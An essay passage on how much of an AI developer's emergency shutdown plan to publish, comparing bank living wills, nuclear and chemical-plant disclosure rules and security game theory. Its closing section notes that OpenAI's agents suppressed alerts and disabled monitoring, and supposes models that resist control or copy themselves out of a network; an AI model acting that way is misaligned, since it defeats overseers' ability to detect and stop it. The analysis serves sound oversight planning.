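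A rival might take more risks if Aldermoor had promised to share its fixes or take over the rival's customers in an emergency. The effect would probably be small, because the rival would still lose money and reputation. The rival might also gain business whenever Aldermoor shut its model down, but that is ordinary competition and would happen whether or not Aldermoor had published its plan.

AI developers are more like the banks. They may take more risks if they expect a government to contain a disaster or pay for it, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people anyway. Governments should be careful about what they promise developers, and Dattani's mutual insurer would help by putting the companies' own money at stake. A good shutdown plan could also make a developer's managers more willing to release a dangerous model. Hiding the plan from the public would not prevent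 that, because the managers would still have read it.

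## The case for publishing part of the plan

Most of the reasons for secrecy apply only to particular passages, such as exact time limits, drill results and lists of known weaknesses. The reasons for openness also apply only to parts of the plan. A voter wants to know who decides, and a hospital wants to know what will keep running, but neither needs a password. Supporters of partial publication therefore want to decide separately whether to publish each entry. The EU's code of practice does something similar for safety frameworks, since officials get the full text and the public gets at most a summary.

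### Sorting the entries

To sort an entry, a developer has to ask who needs it, either to protect themselves or to check on the company, and what a hostile reader could do with it. Aldermoor might divide its plan like this:

| Entry | For the public | For named readers only | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | The kinds of event that oblige staff to act | Alarm settings, for the regulator and auditor | Outsiders can spot a missing event, but a thief could stay just below a known setting. |
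| 2. Decision-maker and deputies | Job titles and the order in which they take over | Names and exact time limits, for the regulator and cloud provider | The public should know which office is responsible. Names expose staff to threats and bribes. |
| 3. Graded actions | The range of actions, up to full shutdown | The accounts that stay connected longest, for the regulator | Customers can prepare for each action, but attackers would try to break into the exempted accounts. |
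| 4. Notification | Whom the company will tell, and how soon | The channels it will use, for the recipients | People who know a warning is due can complain if it doesn't come. |
| 5. Cover for customers | Which kinds of customer get a backup, and for how long | Each customer's own arrangements, for that customer | A hospital can't practise with a backup it hasn't heard of. |
| 6. Technical means and locations | A statement that an auditor has tested the means | Site addresses, for the regulator and emergency services; technical details, for an auditor at the company's offices | Most people have no use for the details, and a saboteur does. |
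| 7. Contacts and credentials | An address for reporting incidents | Duty officers' numbers, for the regulator, cloud provider and other developers | Passwords stay with the staff who use them, because every extra copy is another one to steal. |
| 8. Conditions for restarting | The tests and approvals required | Details of the fault until engineers fix it, for the auditor and any developer with the same flaw | Publication makes it harder to restart early under commercial pressure. |

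American nuclear operators make a comparable division between their emergency plans, which are largely public, and their security plans, which are secret.

The hardest decision is whether to publish the exact values that trigger alarms. Suppose one of Aldermoor's alarms goes off when an unusual amount of data leaves the network. Publishing the figure would let a thief stay below it. But if the company publishes only the word "unusual", outsiders can't tell whether the alarm is sensitive or nearly useless, and managers could raise the figure after a few false alarms without anyone noticing.

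American banking law handles a similar problem with two kinds of trigger. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Anyone can look up that figure, and people split up their deposits to stay under it, so Congress made doing so a crime in 1986. Banks must also report transactions they find suspicious, and they may not tell the customer. The published figure gives thousands of banks one clear rule, and the secret reports catch some of the people who evade it.

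Aldermoor could combine the two approaches by publishing a deadline and privately setting its staff a shorter one. For example, it could promise to restrict the model within an hour of confirming a theft, while expecting staff to do it in ten minutes. The public could hold the company to the hour, but an attacker couldn't count on having that long. Aldermoor would also be less likely to face a lawsuit over a missed deadline. But the company might choose a public deadline so generous that it could never miss it. An auditor who knows both numbers could say publicly whether the gap is reasonable.

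Developers should publish some of the numbers in their plans. Suppose Aldermoor won't restart its model unless it obeys every one of 10,000 test instructions to stop. If the tests resemble real use, that result would give 95% confidence that the model disobeys less than about 0.03% of the time. With 1,000 tests, that limit would be about 0.3%, ten times higher. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the required number, and executives who have published it will find it harder to settle for 1,000 when customers complain. The test questions should stay secret, because a model that had seen them in training might pass without being any safer.

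### Living wills

Since 2012, large American banks have divided the plans for their own failure into public and confidential parts. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, requires them to explain how they could go through bankruptcy quickly without seriously damaging the financial system. These plans, usually called living wills, are the nearest corporate precedent for an AI contingency plan, because in both cases a private company has to plan for a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

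The current rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Resolution Plans* (2019), applies mainly to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The public section of each plan is an executive summary covering the bank's main businesses and subsidiaries, finances, principal officers and regulators. It must also explain how the bank oversees its planning and describe "at a high level" its strategy for bankruptcy, including the range of possible buyers.

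In the full plan, the bank must also estimate how long each step would take, identify weaknesses that could stop the plan from working, explain what it is doing about them, and list the computer systems its managers rely on. It can keep all of this in the confidential section, so it can admit to its regulators the kind of problem that Aldermoor might hide from journalists, such as having only two engineers who can carry out a shutdown.

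Banks can't make a page secret just by putting it in the confidential section, because the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act determine what stays confidential. The rule also gives nobody a right to sue over what a plan contains. A similar clause would make AI developers less afraid to publish, although customers could still sue under other laws.

The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and deals with failed banks, review each plan. They normally have 12 months to respond. If both conclude that a plan is not credible, or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, the bank usually has 90 days to submit a better one. If the new plan is also inadequate, they can restrict the bank's growth or make it hold more capital. If the bank still has no adequate plan after two more years, they can order it to sell parts of its business. Smaller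 flaws are called "shortcomings", which the bank has to address by its next plan.

These penalties are much stronger than any an AI developer faces over a contingency plan. They also depend on the quality of the plan, whereas California's penalties apply when a developer breaks a published framework. A bank gains nothing from being vague with its regulators, because they can reject a vague plan.

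### The 2016 findings

For several years the public could read summaries of the plans, but regulators did not disclose how they decided whether a plan was credible. GAO's *Resolution Plans* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, warned that this secrecy "could undermine public and market confidence in resolution plans". The regulators had taken nine months on average to review a plan, and in their first three rounds they had not jointly rejected any.

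The next day both regulators rejected the plans of five banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). The five were JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's. Citigroup was the only one of the eight banks whose plan neither regulator rejected, and even its plan had shortcomings.

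The regulators published their assessment framework and the letters they had sent to all eight banks. Each letter listed the flaws in a bank's plan and what the bank had to do about them. The public versions had redactions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. None of the banks suffered a run.

The five banks had until 1 October to fix their plans. In December the regulators announced that four had succeeded but Wells Fargo had not. They barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions the following April, after the bank had fixed the remaining problems.

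The public could learn from the letters what people who had read the whole plan thought of it. AI regulators could publish similar letters without publishing any more of the plan itself. A regulator might write that Aldermoor had not shown that its deputies could shut the model down at night, and set a deadline for fixing this. The regulator would have to leave out any flaw that an attacker could exploit before the deadline.

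Bank regulators still publish their criticisms, as the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026) shows. *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that the regulators had doubts about whether American Express's plan would work. But they found no formal deficiencies in any of the 15 plans.

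### What happened to prepared plans in 2023

When GAO reported in 2016, none of the large companies had used its plan in a bankruptcy. The bank failures of 2023 were a harder test of this kind of planning, and the plans played a smaller part than the planners might have hoped.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023. Its customers had withdrawn more than $40 billion the day before and were about to withdraw another $100 billion. Three months earlier, the bank had filed a plan under a separate FDIC rule for insured banks, which focuses more on the practical work of handling a failed bank than section 165(d) does.

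According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), SVB's plan did not list potential buyers or explain how the bank would communicate in a crisis. FDIC staff were still reviewing the plan when SVB failed and had not yet given the bank feedback. The division leading the response already had the plan, but a second division that also had to respond got access only on 9 March, and its officials said the delay had hindered their initial response. Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, had no plan because its first was not due until June.

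The FDIC had contributed to the delay by suspending the filing requirement in 2018 while it considered changing the rules. Without that suspension, SVB would probably have filed its first plan in 2019. The FDIC's timetable was also far too slow. It allowed up to 90 days for the final preparations before a failure, but the agency had only one day before SVB failed.

Publishing more of SVB's plan probably wouldn't have helped, since the plan was so new and thin. The more useful lesson for AI regulators is that filing the confidential part of a plan with an authority achieves much less if some of the officials who would respond to an emergency haven't seen it. An AI regulator would need to give its duty officers access well before one of them gets a call from Aldermoor.

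Credit Suisse had a much better plan. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, gave the bank full marks for resolution planning in a report covering the period before its rescue, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). By the weekend of 18 March 2023, FINMA and its foreign counterparts were ready to carry out a resolution, the official process for dealing with a failing bank. They would have wiped out the shareholders and turned more than 50 billion Swiss francs of the bank's debt into new shares. The bank would have reopened on Monday with far more capital than regulators required.

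The Swiss authorities chose a merger with UBS instead. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by an international body of financial authorities, gives their reasons. Several American banks had just failed, and the authorities feared that imposing such large losses on bondholders might spread the panic. They also doubted that customers would trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse, and thought a merger would give everyone certainty immediately. The government used emergency powers to deny both banks' shareholders a vote on the deal, and guaranteed UBS against up to 9 billion francs of losses.

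The authorities had prepared thoroughly for one kind of resolution, but had not actively planned to sell the whole of Credit Suisse in one, because they considered the bank too large and complex. The bank also had its own recovery plan for saving itself, and FINMA had reviewed and approved the measures in it. FINMA (2023) admitted that Credit Suisse could not carry out some of those measures as intended.

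People disagree about whether this counts as a failure of planning. The Financial Stability Board argues that preparation gave the Swiss a workable alternative in case the merger talks collapsed, but the board was judging a system it had designed. Switzerland's Expert Group on Banking Stability thought the merger raised questions about whether the country's rules for failing banks were viable. A parliamentary inquiry found that the merger helped prevent a global financial crisis, according to *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle* (Wenger, 2025). These judgements can all be right, since the plan may have strengthened the authorities' position even though it went unused, and they may have been right not to use it.

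The episode suggests that the public part of an AI developer's plan should set out the full range of responses and say who may choose among them. Large investors told the Financial Stability Board that the market had expected a resolution, in line with the international rules that regulators had spent years explaining. When the Swiss did something else, authorities elsewhere had to reassure investors about how they would treat similar bonds. If Aldermoor published only its preferred response, its customers might likewise plan for that one and be unprepared for another.

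In Britain, a public announcement helped the authorities find a better option than the one in their plan. The Bank of England announced on Friday 10 March that it intended to put SVB's British subsidiary through an insolvency procedure, as it had planned to do if the subsidiary failed. The announcement attracted potential buyers, and by Monday the Bank had sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. An AI developer that announced an imminent shutdown might get similar offers of help, for example from a rival with spare computing power.

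Since 2023 the FDIC has put less emphasis on long documents. Travis Hill, who runs the FDIC, argued in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (Hill, 2025) for testing what banks can do instead of reading "static plans". For example, he says a list of key employees in a plan is less useful than the bank's ability to produce an accurate one on the day it fails. The FDIC has also stopped judging insured banks' plans by whether they are credible, a standard Hill calls highly subjective, though section 165(d) plans still have to meet it. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed reducing the planning requirements further, according to *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (Sanneh, 2026).

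The banks have an interest in writing less, but Hill's example applies well to AI. Aldermoor's contacts, credentials and technical details could be out of date within weeks. A regulator would learn more by phoning the duty officer at one in the morning than by reading the officer's number in a filing.

### A registry of responses

Under section 165(d), each bank plans for its own failure. In an AI emergency, several organisations would have to act at the same time, and their plans might conflict. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to find such conflicts in advance.

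A public authority would run the registry. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a developer's network but fails to improve itself. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file a response to every relevant scenario. They would state what would make them act, what they would do, and what money, staff or equipment they had set aside.

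The filings would be dated and follow a standard format, so the registry's staff could compare them and tell the organisations about any gaps or overlaps. If Aldermoor and two other developers had all chosen the same rival as their hospitals' backup, the staff would see the problem when they compared the plans. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

Mengesha suggests that the scenarios could be widely available, while only the authority and the organisations concerned would see the responses and the analysis of how they fit together. That would put most of the eight entries out of public view. The registry could still work alongside a public outline, because people would use the outline to judge the company, and the organisations would use the registry to coordinate with one another.

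The authority would reward good filings, perhaps with lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power, or permission to compete for government contracts. A plan's quality score could also affect how often auditors visit and how much capital the company has to hold. Organisations might have to post a bond, which they would lose if one of their declared triggers occurred and they failed to act.

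The bond would make promises more credible, but it could also distort them. Suppose Aldermoor would lose $50 million if it failed to shut down when a trigger occurred. Its lawyers would want that trigger to be as narrow as possible, for much the same reason that California's penalties encourage vague frameworks. And if a shutdown would do harm in a particular emergency, executives might order it anyway to save the money. The authority would need to reward broad triggers when it scored the plans, and return the bond when a company could show good reason for departing from its plan.

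Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail in other ways. Organisations might file impressive responses that they could not or would not carry out, or treat filing as a substitute for preparation. The companies might also persuade the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. Credit Suisse's full marks show the risk of scoring plans on paper. Still, Mengesha thinks a basic version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the filings, and regular exercises. A few developers and cloud providers could start one without waiting for a law.

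### Objections from both sides

Supporters of full publication expect companies to put everything interesting in the confidential part, and the banks' experience partly supports this. As *Federal Banking Regulators Post Public Segments of Resolution Plans* explains, the banks decided how to divide their plans, and regulators had to issue guidance asking for more detail in the public sections. Only two of the eleven items on the rule's list for the public section are specifically about planning for failure. Large banks publish much of the rest anyway, such as information about their finances and foreign operations.

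A better list would include questions that a company can't answer with generalities. Which job title has the authority to shut the model down? Who takes over if that person doesn't answer? Within how many hours will customers hear about it? Aldermoor could still give a bad answer, but readers could see that it was bad.

Companies might also abuse redaction by calling a passage sensitive when it is merely embarrassing. A 1976 law on toxic substances gave American chemical companies wide freedom to claim confidentiality. In 2005, congressional auditors reported that companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95% of their notices about new chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency had the staff to challenge only about 14 submissions a year, and when it did, the companies withdrew nearly all of the challenged claims. That suggests that many of the other claims were weak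 too, although the agency presumably chose to challenge the ones that looked weakest.

Congress changed the law in 2016. Companies now have to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, the agency has to review a share of those claims, and most expire after ten years unless the company renews them. Similar rules could apply to AI developers' redactions, but with a much shorter expiry period, because a technical detail may be out of date after two years. California makes developers justify their redactions, but it doesn't routinely send officials the full text, so nobody can check whether the justifications are valid.

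Even an honest redaction is little use if the company can later rewrite the hidden text. Aldermoor could guard against suspicion of such rewriting by publishing a cryptographic hash of its full plan, a short string of characters computed from the document. The hash reveals practically nothing about the contents, but changing a single word of the plan produces a different hash. After an incident, investigators could confirm that the company had given them the same plan it had before. If OpenAI had published a hash of its response plan in May, investigators could now check whether they have the version its staff had in July, provided that the company recorded any changes in between.

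Those who favour secrecy object that even an outline can help attackers. If Aldermoor announces that hospitals will switch to an older model, an attacker learns that it may be worth disabling that model first. If it lists the approvals needed for a restart, an extortionist learns whom to pressure. Harmless facts can also become dangerous in combination, for instance if a public job title leads to a name on a networking site and then to a home address.

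These drawbacks are real, and no way of dividing the plan removes them. But for some entries, people need the outline. Thousands of hospital staff would have to know about the older model to practise with it, so Aldermoor could not keep its existence secret for long and would have to protect it as well as the main one. It is less clear whether to publish the order in which deputies take over. Customers can manage without it, and a company that had received threats against its staff could reasonably publish only the most senior job title.

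## Whether publication helps attackers

An outline of a plan helps attackers only if it contains something useful that they did not know and could not easily find out. Cryptographers and game theorists have studied when that is likely, and US regulators have had to decide what to publish about nuclear and chemical plants. None of them has measured how many attacks publication causes, but their work helps show which details are dangerous.

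### Designs, keys and hidden pits

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. The best known is that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy steals its design. Its security should depend on the key, a short piece of secret information that the sender and recipient share. An army that loses a cipher machine can change its keys overnight, but might need years to design and distribute a new machine.

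Kerckhoffs argued that cipher designers should assume the enemy has the design, though an army can still keep it secret as an extra precaution. For Aldermoor, the principle suggests asking whether its shutdown would still work if a thief had read the whole plan except the passwords. If it wouldn't, the company has a problem even if it never publishes the plan, because a dismissed employee could take a copy.

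Some secrets in the plan are hard to replace. Engineers can change a leaked password in seconds, but Aldermoor can't move a data centre just because its address has leaked. That gives the company more reason both to hide such facts and to worry about relying on their secrecy.

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy while many programmers believe there is "no security through obscurity". His example is a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser but won't catch that person's friends once they know where it is. A hidden camera stays useful for much longer, because a burglar can come and go without learning that it exists.

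Secrecy works best when attackers get few attempts and learn little from each one. Hackers can easily probe a firewall thousands of times and share what they find, so its designers have to assume that attackers will learn how it works. Defenders can slow this learning by changing their hidden defenses between attacks.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reduced the problem to how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The combinations give four cases:

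| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish, so that outsiders can find and fix faults | Public domain: hiding the information achieves little |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell the defenders who need it, and try to keep it from others | Military: keep it secret |

The division of Aldermoor's plan into public and confidential parts follows much the same logic. Swire explains that secrecy does little harm to a military base, because commanders know who the defenders are and can order them to improve the defences. Disclosure is more useful when there are many outside users and no good way to reach only the friendly ones. A company like Aldermoor might need both approaches, because it can give orders to its own engineers in private but has no such control over thousands of hospital staff.

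An emergency plan is also harder to probe than a firewall. Attackers can try Aldermoor's login page every day, but they can't measure how long a full shutdown takes without causing one. The plan may therefore stay secret longer than the defences attackers meet first, at least until a real incident reveals how the company responds.

Swire's model ranks the effects of disclosure as high or low without attaching numbers, as the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) pointed out. It also assumes that the person deciding wants the best outcome for everyone. But Swire warned in 2001 that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their security than is good for society. A follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes the wish to be secure from the wish to beat competitors. When Aldermoor's executives call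 a passage too dangerous to publish, they may have either motive or both.

### One team, two sites

A small example shows how a defender can publish a rule without telling attackers where to strike. Suppose Aldermoor has two sites and one response team, which can cover only one site each night. Site A is worth 3 to an attacker and site B is worth 1. An attacker gains a site's value by striking it when it is uncovered, and gains nothing if it is covered. Aldermoor loses whatever the attacker gains, which makes this a zero-sum game.

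If the team always covered A and everyone knew it, attackers would go to B and gain 1. Aldermoor can do better by choosing the site at random each night, covering A with probability *p*. Attackers then gain an average of 3 × (1 − *p*) at A and *p* at B. Both equal 0.75 when *p* is three-quarters. Any other *p* would let attackers gain more than that at one of the sites, so the best rule to publish is that the team covers A with probability three-quarters each night.

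The alternative is to cover A every night and tell nobody. Attackers who guess at random gain nothing when they choose A and 1 when they choose B, so they average 0.5. If the rule leaks, they always choose B and gain 1. With a leak probability of *q*, their average is 0.5 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q*, which equals 0.75, their average under publication, when *q* is one half. Publication is therefore better if a leak is more likely than not, and otherwise secrecy is at least as good.

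| Rule | Attackers guess at random | Attackers know the rule | Attackers know where the team is tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cover A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cover A three nights in four, at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

As the last column shows, Aldermoor must still hide where the team is each night. Attackers who know this gain 1 on the three nights in four when the team is at A and 3 on the other night, for an average of 1.5, which is twice what they gain from knowing only the rule. The rule corresponds to Kerckhoffs's published cipher, and the team's location each night to the key. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this idea in 2007, with software that chose checkpoint times and places at random but favoured the more important ones.

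The example overstates the value of secrecy in one way, because it assumes that attackers who haven't seen the plan guess at random. They may instead work out that Aldermoor will protect its more valuable site, and attack B without seeing a leaked document. A plan that outsiders can work out is as bad as one that has leaked, so *q* has to include both possibilities.

It also leaves out the benefits of publication to everyone except Aldermoor and its attackers. If people at both sites used the published rule to prepare, and this cut the harm from any attack by a third, the average loss would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, the same as with a secret rule that never leaked. Publication might also deter attackers altogether. If an attack cost 0.8 to mount, attackers would expect to lose by attacking a company with the published rule.

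The example assumes, however, that attackers already know what each site is worth. If they couldn't tell which site was the valuable one, they could do no better than guess at random, and publishing a rule that favoured A would show them that it was A. Whether game theorists recommend secrecy depends largely on whether the defender has private information of this kind.

Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier, who study security decisions, have built several models of whether defenders should disclose their defences. In one from 2007, a defender divides money between protection against terrorism and protection against natural disasters. She can disclose the division or keep it secret, and the attacker knows everything else relevant. Honest disclosure is always at least as good for her as secrecy in this model. One reason disclosure can help is that a defender who shows her defences can influence where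 the attack falls. In *Choosing What to Protect* (2005), strengthening one location makes an attack on the others more likely.

The result changes when the attacker is unsure what kind of defender they face. In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, Zhuang and Bier (2011) model a defender who can tell the truth, lie or say nothing. Some defenders with private information did better by lying or saying nothing. For example, a weakly protected company may pass for a well-protected one if both keep quiet.

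*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extended the analysis to repeated attacks. In each period, the defender pays either for short-term protection, such as police patrols, or for equipment that keeps some of its value in later periods. In the paper's numerical examples, some defenders gained from secrecy or deception even though honesty was cheaper. But if attackers could see each period's defences once the period was over, a defender could benefit only once from hiding them, because attackers then knew what kind of defender they faced.

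Aldermoor's private information is whatever outsiders can't see about its strength, such as which deputy failed the last drill. The models support hiding that information, but give much less support to hiding that the company has deputies, which an attacker would assume anyway. Lying is not a practical option because California bars developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

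A developer can also reveal weakness by not publishing. If well-prepared developers publish their audit results because these make them look strong, attackers may infer that the others are poorly prepared. Secrecy would then protect a weak developer much less, although the developer would also have a stronger reason to improve.

Few parts of a contingency plan can be random. Aldermoor can vary the timing of its guard patrols and security checks, but it would make no sense to decide at random whether to shut down a dangerous model. The fixed parts of the plan need to work even if attackers have read them.

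### Nuclear plants

American nuclear operators have largely public emergency plans for protecting people if radiation escapes, but they keep their security plans for stopping intruders secret.

Most of the rules on emergency plans date from 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will not license a reactor to operate unless it finds "reasonable assurance" that people can and will take adequate protective measures in an emergency. Operators, states and local governments must plan for direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles of the plant, and for contaminated food and water within about 50 miles. The Federal Emergency Management Agency reviews the plans for the area outside the plant. The operator and local authorities practise them together at least every two years, and federal evaluators publish reports on how well the authorities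 did.

A nuclear plant's emergency plan assigns events to four classes, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency". Once the operator declares an emergency, it has 15 minutes to notify state and local officials. People who live within ten miles receive information every year about warnings and what to do when they hear one. Evacuation routes have to be public so that these residents can follow them.

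Congress created a separate category called Safeguards Information in 1980. It covers security plans, alarm layouts, the size and weapons of the guard force, and the operator's contingency plan for an attack. The information is not classified, but people may read it only if they need it for their work and have passed a background check. Anyone who discloses it without permission can face civil or criminal penalties.

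The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a general description of the attack that a nuclear plant must be able to resist. The description includes well-trained and heavily armed intruders, help from an insider, and vehicle bombs. The commission keeps the number of intruders and the details of their weapons secret. Citizens can therefore object if the description omits a whole kind of attack, but attackers can't calculate exactly how large a force they would need.

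After the attacks of September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took its website offline and later restored it without some of the documents. It also ordered nuclear plants to strengthen their security. In 2004 it stopped publishing security inspection results, but in 2006 it began releasing the cover letters, which show whether inspectors found a problem but not what it was. A 2005 law required the commission to hold mock attacks on each plant at least every three years and to send Congress an annual report with a public version.

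Emergency plans remained largely public throughout. The NRC responded to terrorism by changing emergency exercises rather than by treating evacuation routes as too dangerous to share. Since 2011, its rules have required operators to include attacks in their exercise cycle.

Secrecy about security also has a drawback. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) argue that revealing a target's weaknesses can be worthwhile if nobody would otherwise fix them. Their example is a series of public reports in which congressional auditors described poor defences at nuclear plants. They credit the reports with helping to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. Terrorists might also have learned from the reports that the plants were vulnerable, so the benefit depended on operators fixing the problems before anyone exploited them.

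Officials rarely err towards openness. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 people who worked in homeland security for government or industry. Two-thirds said the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had increased since 2000, and only five said it had decreased.

No terrorist is known to have used a published emergency plan to attack an American nuclear plant. This is reassuring but limited evidence that publication doesn't help attackers. Even if such attacks happened on average once every 15 years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 45 years. The plants also have armed guards and secret security plans, which may have deterred people who had read the public emergency plans.

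Opponents of the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York, rather than attackers, used emergency planning against it. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that the area around the new plant could not be safely evacuated and refused to take part in emergency planning. The plant never operated commercially. An AI company might regard such opposition as the real danger of publishing its plans, but public planning is supposed to let local officials say when an evacuation won't work.

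AI contingency plans are harder to split into public and secret parts than nuclear ones. A reactor accident usually involves no enemy, so the operator can publish its accident plan and keep its plan for intruders secret. An AI emergency may be caused by someone who has stolen the weights or by a model that resists control, and either might read the plan for responding to the emergency. Aldermoor can still publish what customers should do, but even its accident plan may contain information that would help an enemy.

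### Worst-case data from chemical plants

In the late 1990s the US government had to decide whether to put information about dangerous chemical sites online. The Clean Air Act required more than 15,000 facilities that handled hazardous chemicals to prepare risk management plans for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan included a worst-case accident, with estimates of how far a toxic cloud, fire or explosion could cause harm and how many people lived within that distance. Congress had required the plans to be public, and the EPA designed them as electronic forms that it could post on the internet.

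The Federal Bureau of Investigation objected that anyone in the world could search the forms anonymously for targets. The EPA posted the plans without the worst-case sections, but people could still have requested the complete database under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1999 Congress passed a law that exempted the data from such requests for at least a year. The law required the government to compare the extra risk of crime with the accidents that publication might prevent, and then to write rules.

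The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) found a "real and credible" risk that terrorists would try to cause a chemical release. The department said the database would offer them "one-stop shopping" for the best targets. It was particularly worried about anonymous access, which the internet made almost impossible to monitor.

Critics replied that much of the information was already available and that it fell well short of instructions for an attack. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), the EPA and Department of Justice accepted both points but thought they missed the danger. An attacker with enough effort and expertise could work out similar figures for one plant, but no public source let people compare thousands of plants by the number of people each could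 harm. One critic asked why the government didn't also hide baseball schedules and stadium capacities. The agencies answered that a chemical plant, unlike a crowded stadium, can itself become a weapon.

The case for publication relied largely on data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the pollution that plants routinely emit. Plants that the press named as the "worst polluters" later cut their emissions by a larger proportion than others. Some of that difference may have arisen because plants with unusually high emissions have the easiest cuts to make. However, the EPA found that even plants with fairly low emissions made larger cuts if they had received bad publicity. It concluded that publishing worst-case data would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents.

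The agencies could not compare the two effects directly because they lacked the data to estimate how many deaths any policy would prevent or cause. The United States had suffered many accidental releases but no successful terrorist release, although the police had foiled two recent plots. The agencies made a reasonable judgement, without measurements to support it, to give priority to the risk of attack. They reasoned that a deliberate release could do more harm than a typical accident, and that attackers could use the data immediately while safety improvements would take time.

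The resulting rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), were still in force in August 2026. They restrict how people get the data more than who may know it:

- The government must provide at least 50 reading rooms. Visitors may take notes but not copies, and with photo identification they can see the data for up to ten facilities a month anywhere in the country. They can also see data for all the facilities that threaten the area where they live or work.
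- People can enter an address online and learn whether it might be within reach of an accident.
- The EPA may post technical details such as the assumed wind speed and the plant's safety systems, but not the distance or the number of people at risk.
- Local officials may tell residents the figures, as long as they don't hand over the official form or database.

The government set up 55 reading rooms, according to a 2025 notice in the Federal Register. Residents can therefore learn a good deal about a nearby plant, but finding the deadliest plant in the country would take months of visits under one's own name.

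The arrangement has worked less well for residents than its design suggests. In a proposal to revise its safety rules, the EPA (2026) admitted that even large states have few reading rooms, and that these are generally not close to the communities at risk. Local emergency planning committees are supposed to help, but about a third of those in the EPA's figures are inactive or of unknown status.

The EPA also reported that it knew of no new data linking the disclosure of sensitive information from the plans to more crime or deliberate releases. It cited a database of attacks on industrial plants, which contained no terrorist attack on a processing plant in North America since the 1970s. These findings can't show that full publication would be safe, because the most sensitive figures have never been available in one searchable public source. But they weaken the case for hiding the rest of the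 plans, and Congress never asked the agency to hide those parts.

Under the proposal, the EPA would share the less sensitive information through an online tool that people could search by county or facility name, but without a map. The tool would replace a 2024 requirement for plants to answer requests from people who live, work or spend a lot of time within six miles. The EPA estimated that this requirement would cost $12.8 million a year. The agency also asked for comments on taking the tool offline permanently. In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

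The worry about "one-stop shopping" applies only to part of an AI plan. Leading developers are so few that an attacker could compare their public plans in an afternoon, whatever format they used. But Aldermoor may have thousands of customers, and a list of the ones with no working backup would closely resemble the chemical database. The company could let patients check whether their own hospital has a backup without publishing the list, just as residents can check their own address.

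### AI models as readers

Unlike a reactor, an AI model can read emergency plans. It might have learned about Aldermoor's from its training text, or might look the plan up while working as an agent. The model might belong to Aldermoor, a rival or an attacker.

Language models can act on information that appeared only in their training data. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on statements about fictional chatbots, for example that one called Pangolin answers in German. When the researchers asked a model to reply as Pangolin, it often did so in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin's answers. This worked only when the training data contained many rewordings of the same fact, and larger models did better.

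A single page on Aldermoor's website might therefore have little effect on a model compared with a plan that hundreds of journalists had paraphrased. The difference matters less for an agent with internet access, which can look up the plan. Developers should follow Kerckhoffs and assume that any capable model has access to whatever they have published.

Developers can't safely assume that an AI system has no access to the unpublished parts of a contingency plan. A company's own agents may work on the computers where staff keep the confidential version. OpenAI's agents proved able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so the system a plan is meant to control may be able to read it on an ordinary shared drive, even if voters and journalists can't.

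Nuclear industry rules allow staff to work on Safeguards Information only on computers that are not connected to any network open to unauthorised people. Aldermoor could keep its alarm settings and technical details on similar machines, with paper copies for emergencies, and treat its AI agents as unauthorised users. But separate copies go out of date, and staff couldn't ask an AI assistant to help them follow the plan in a crisis. Any model that monitors other models would still need access to some of the triggers.

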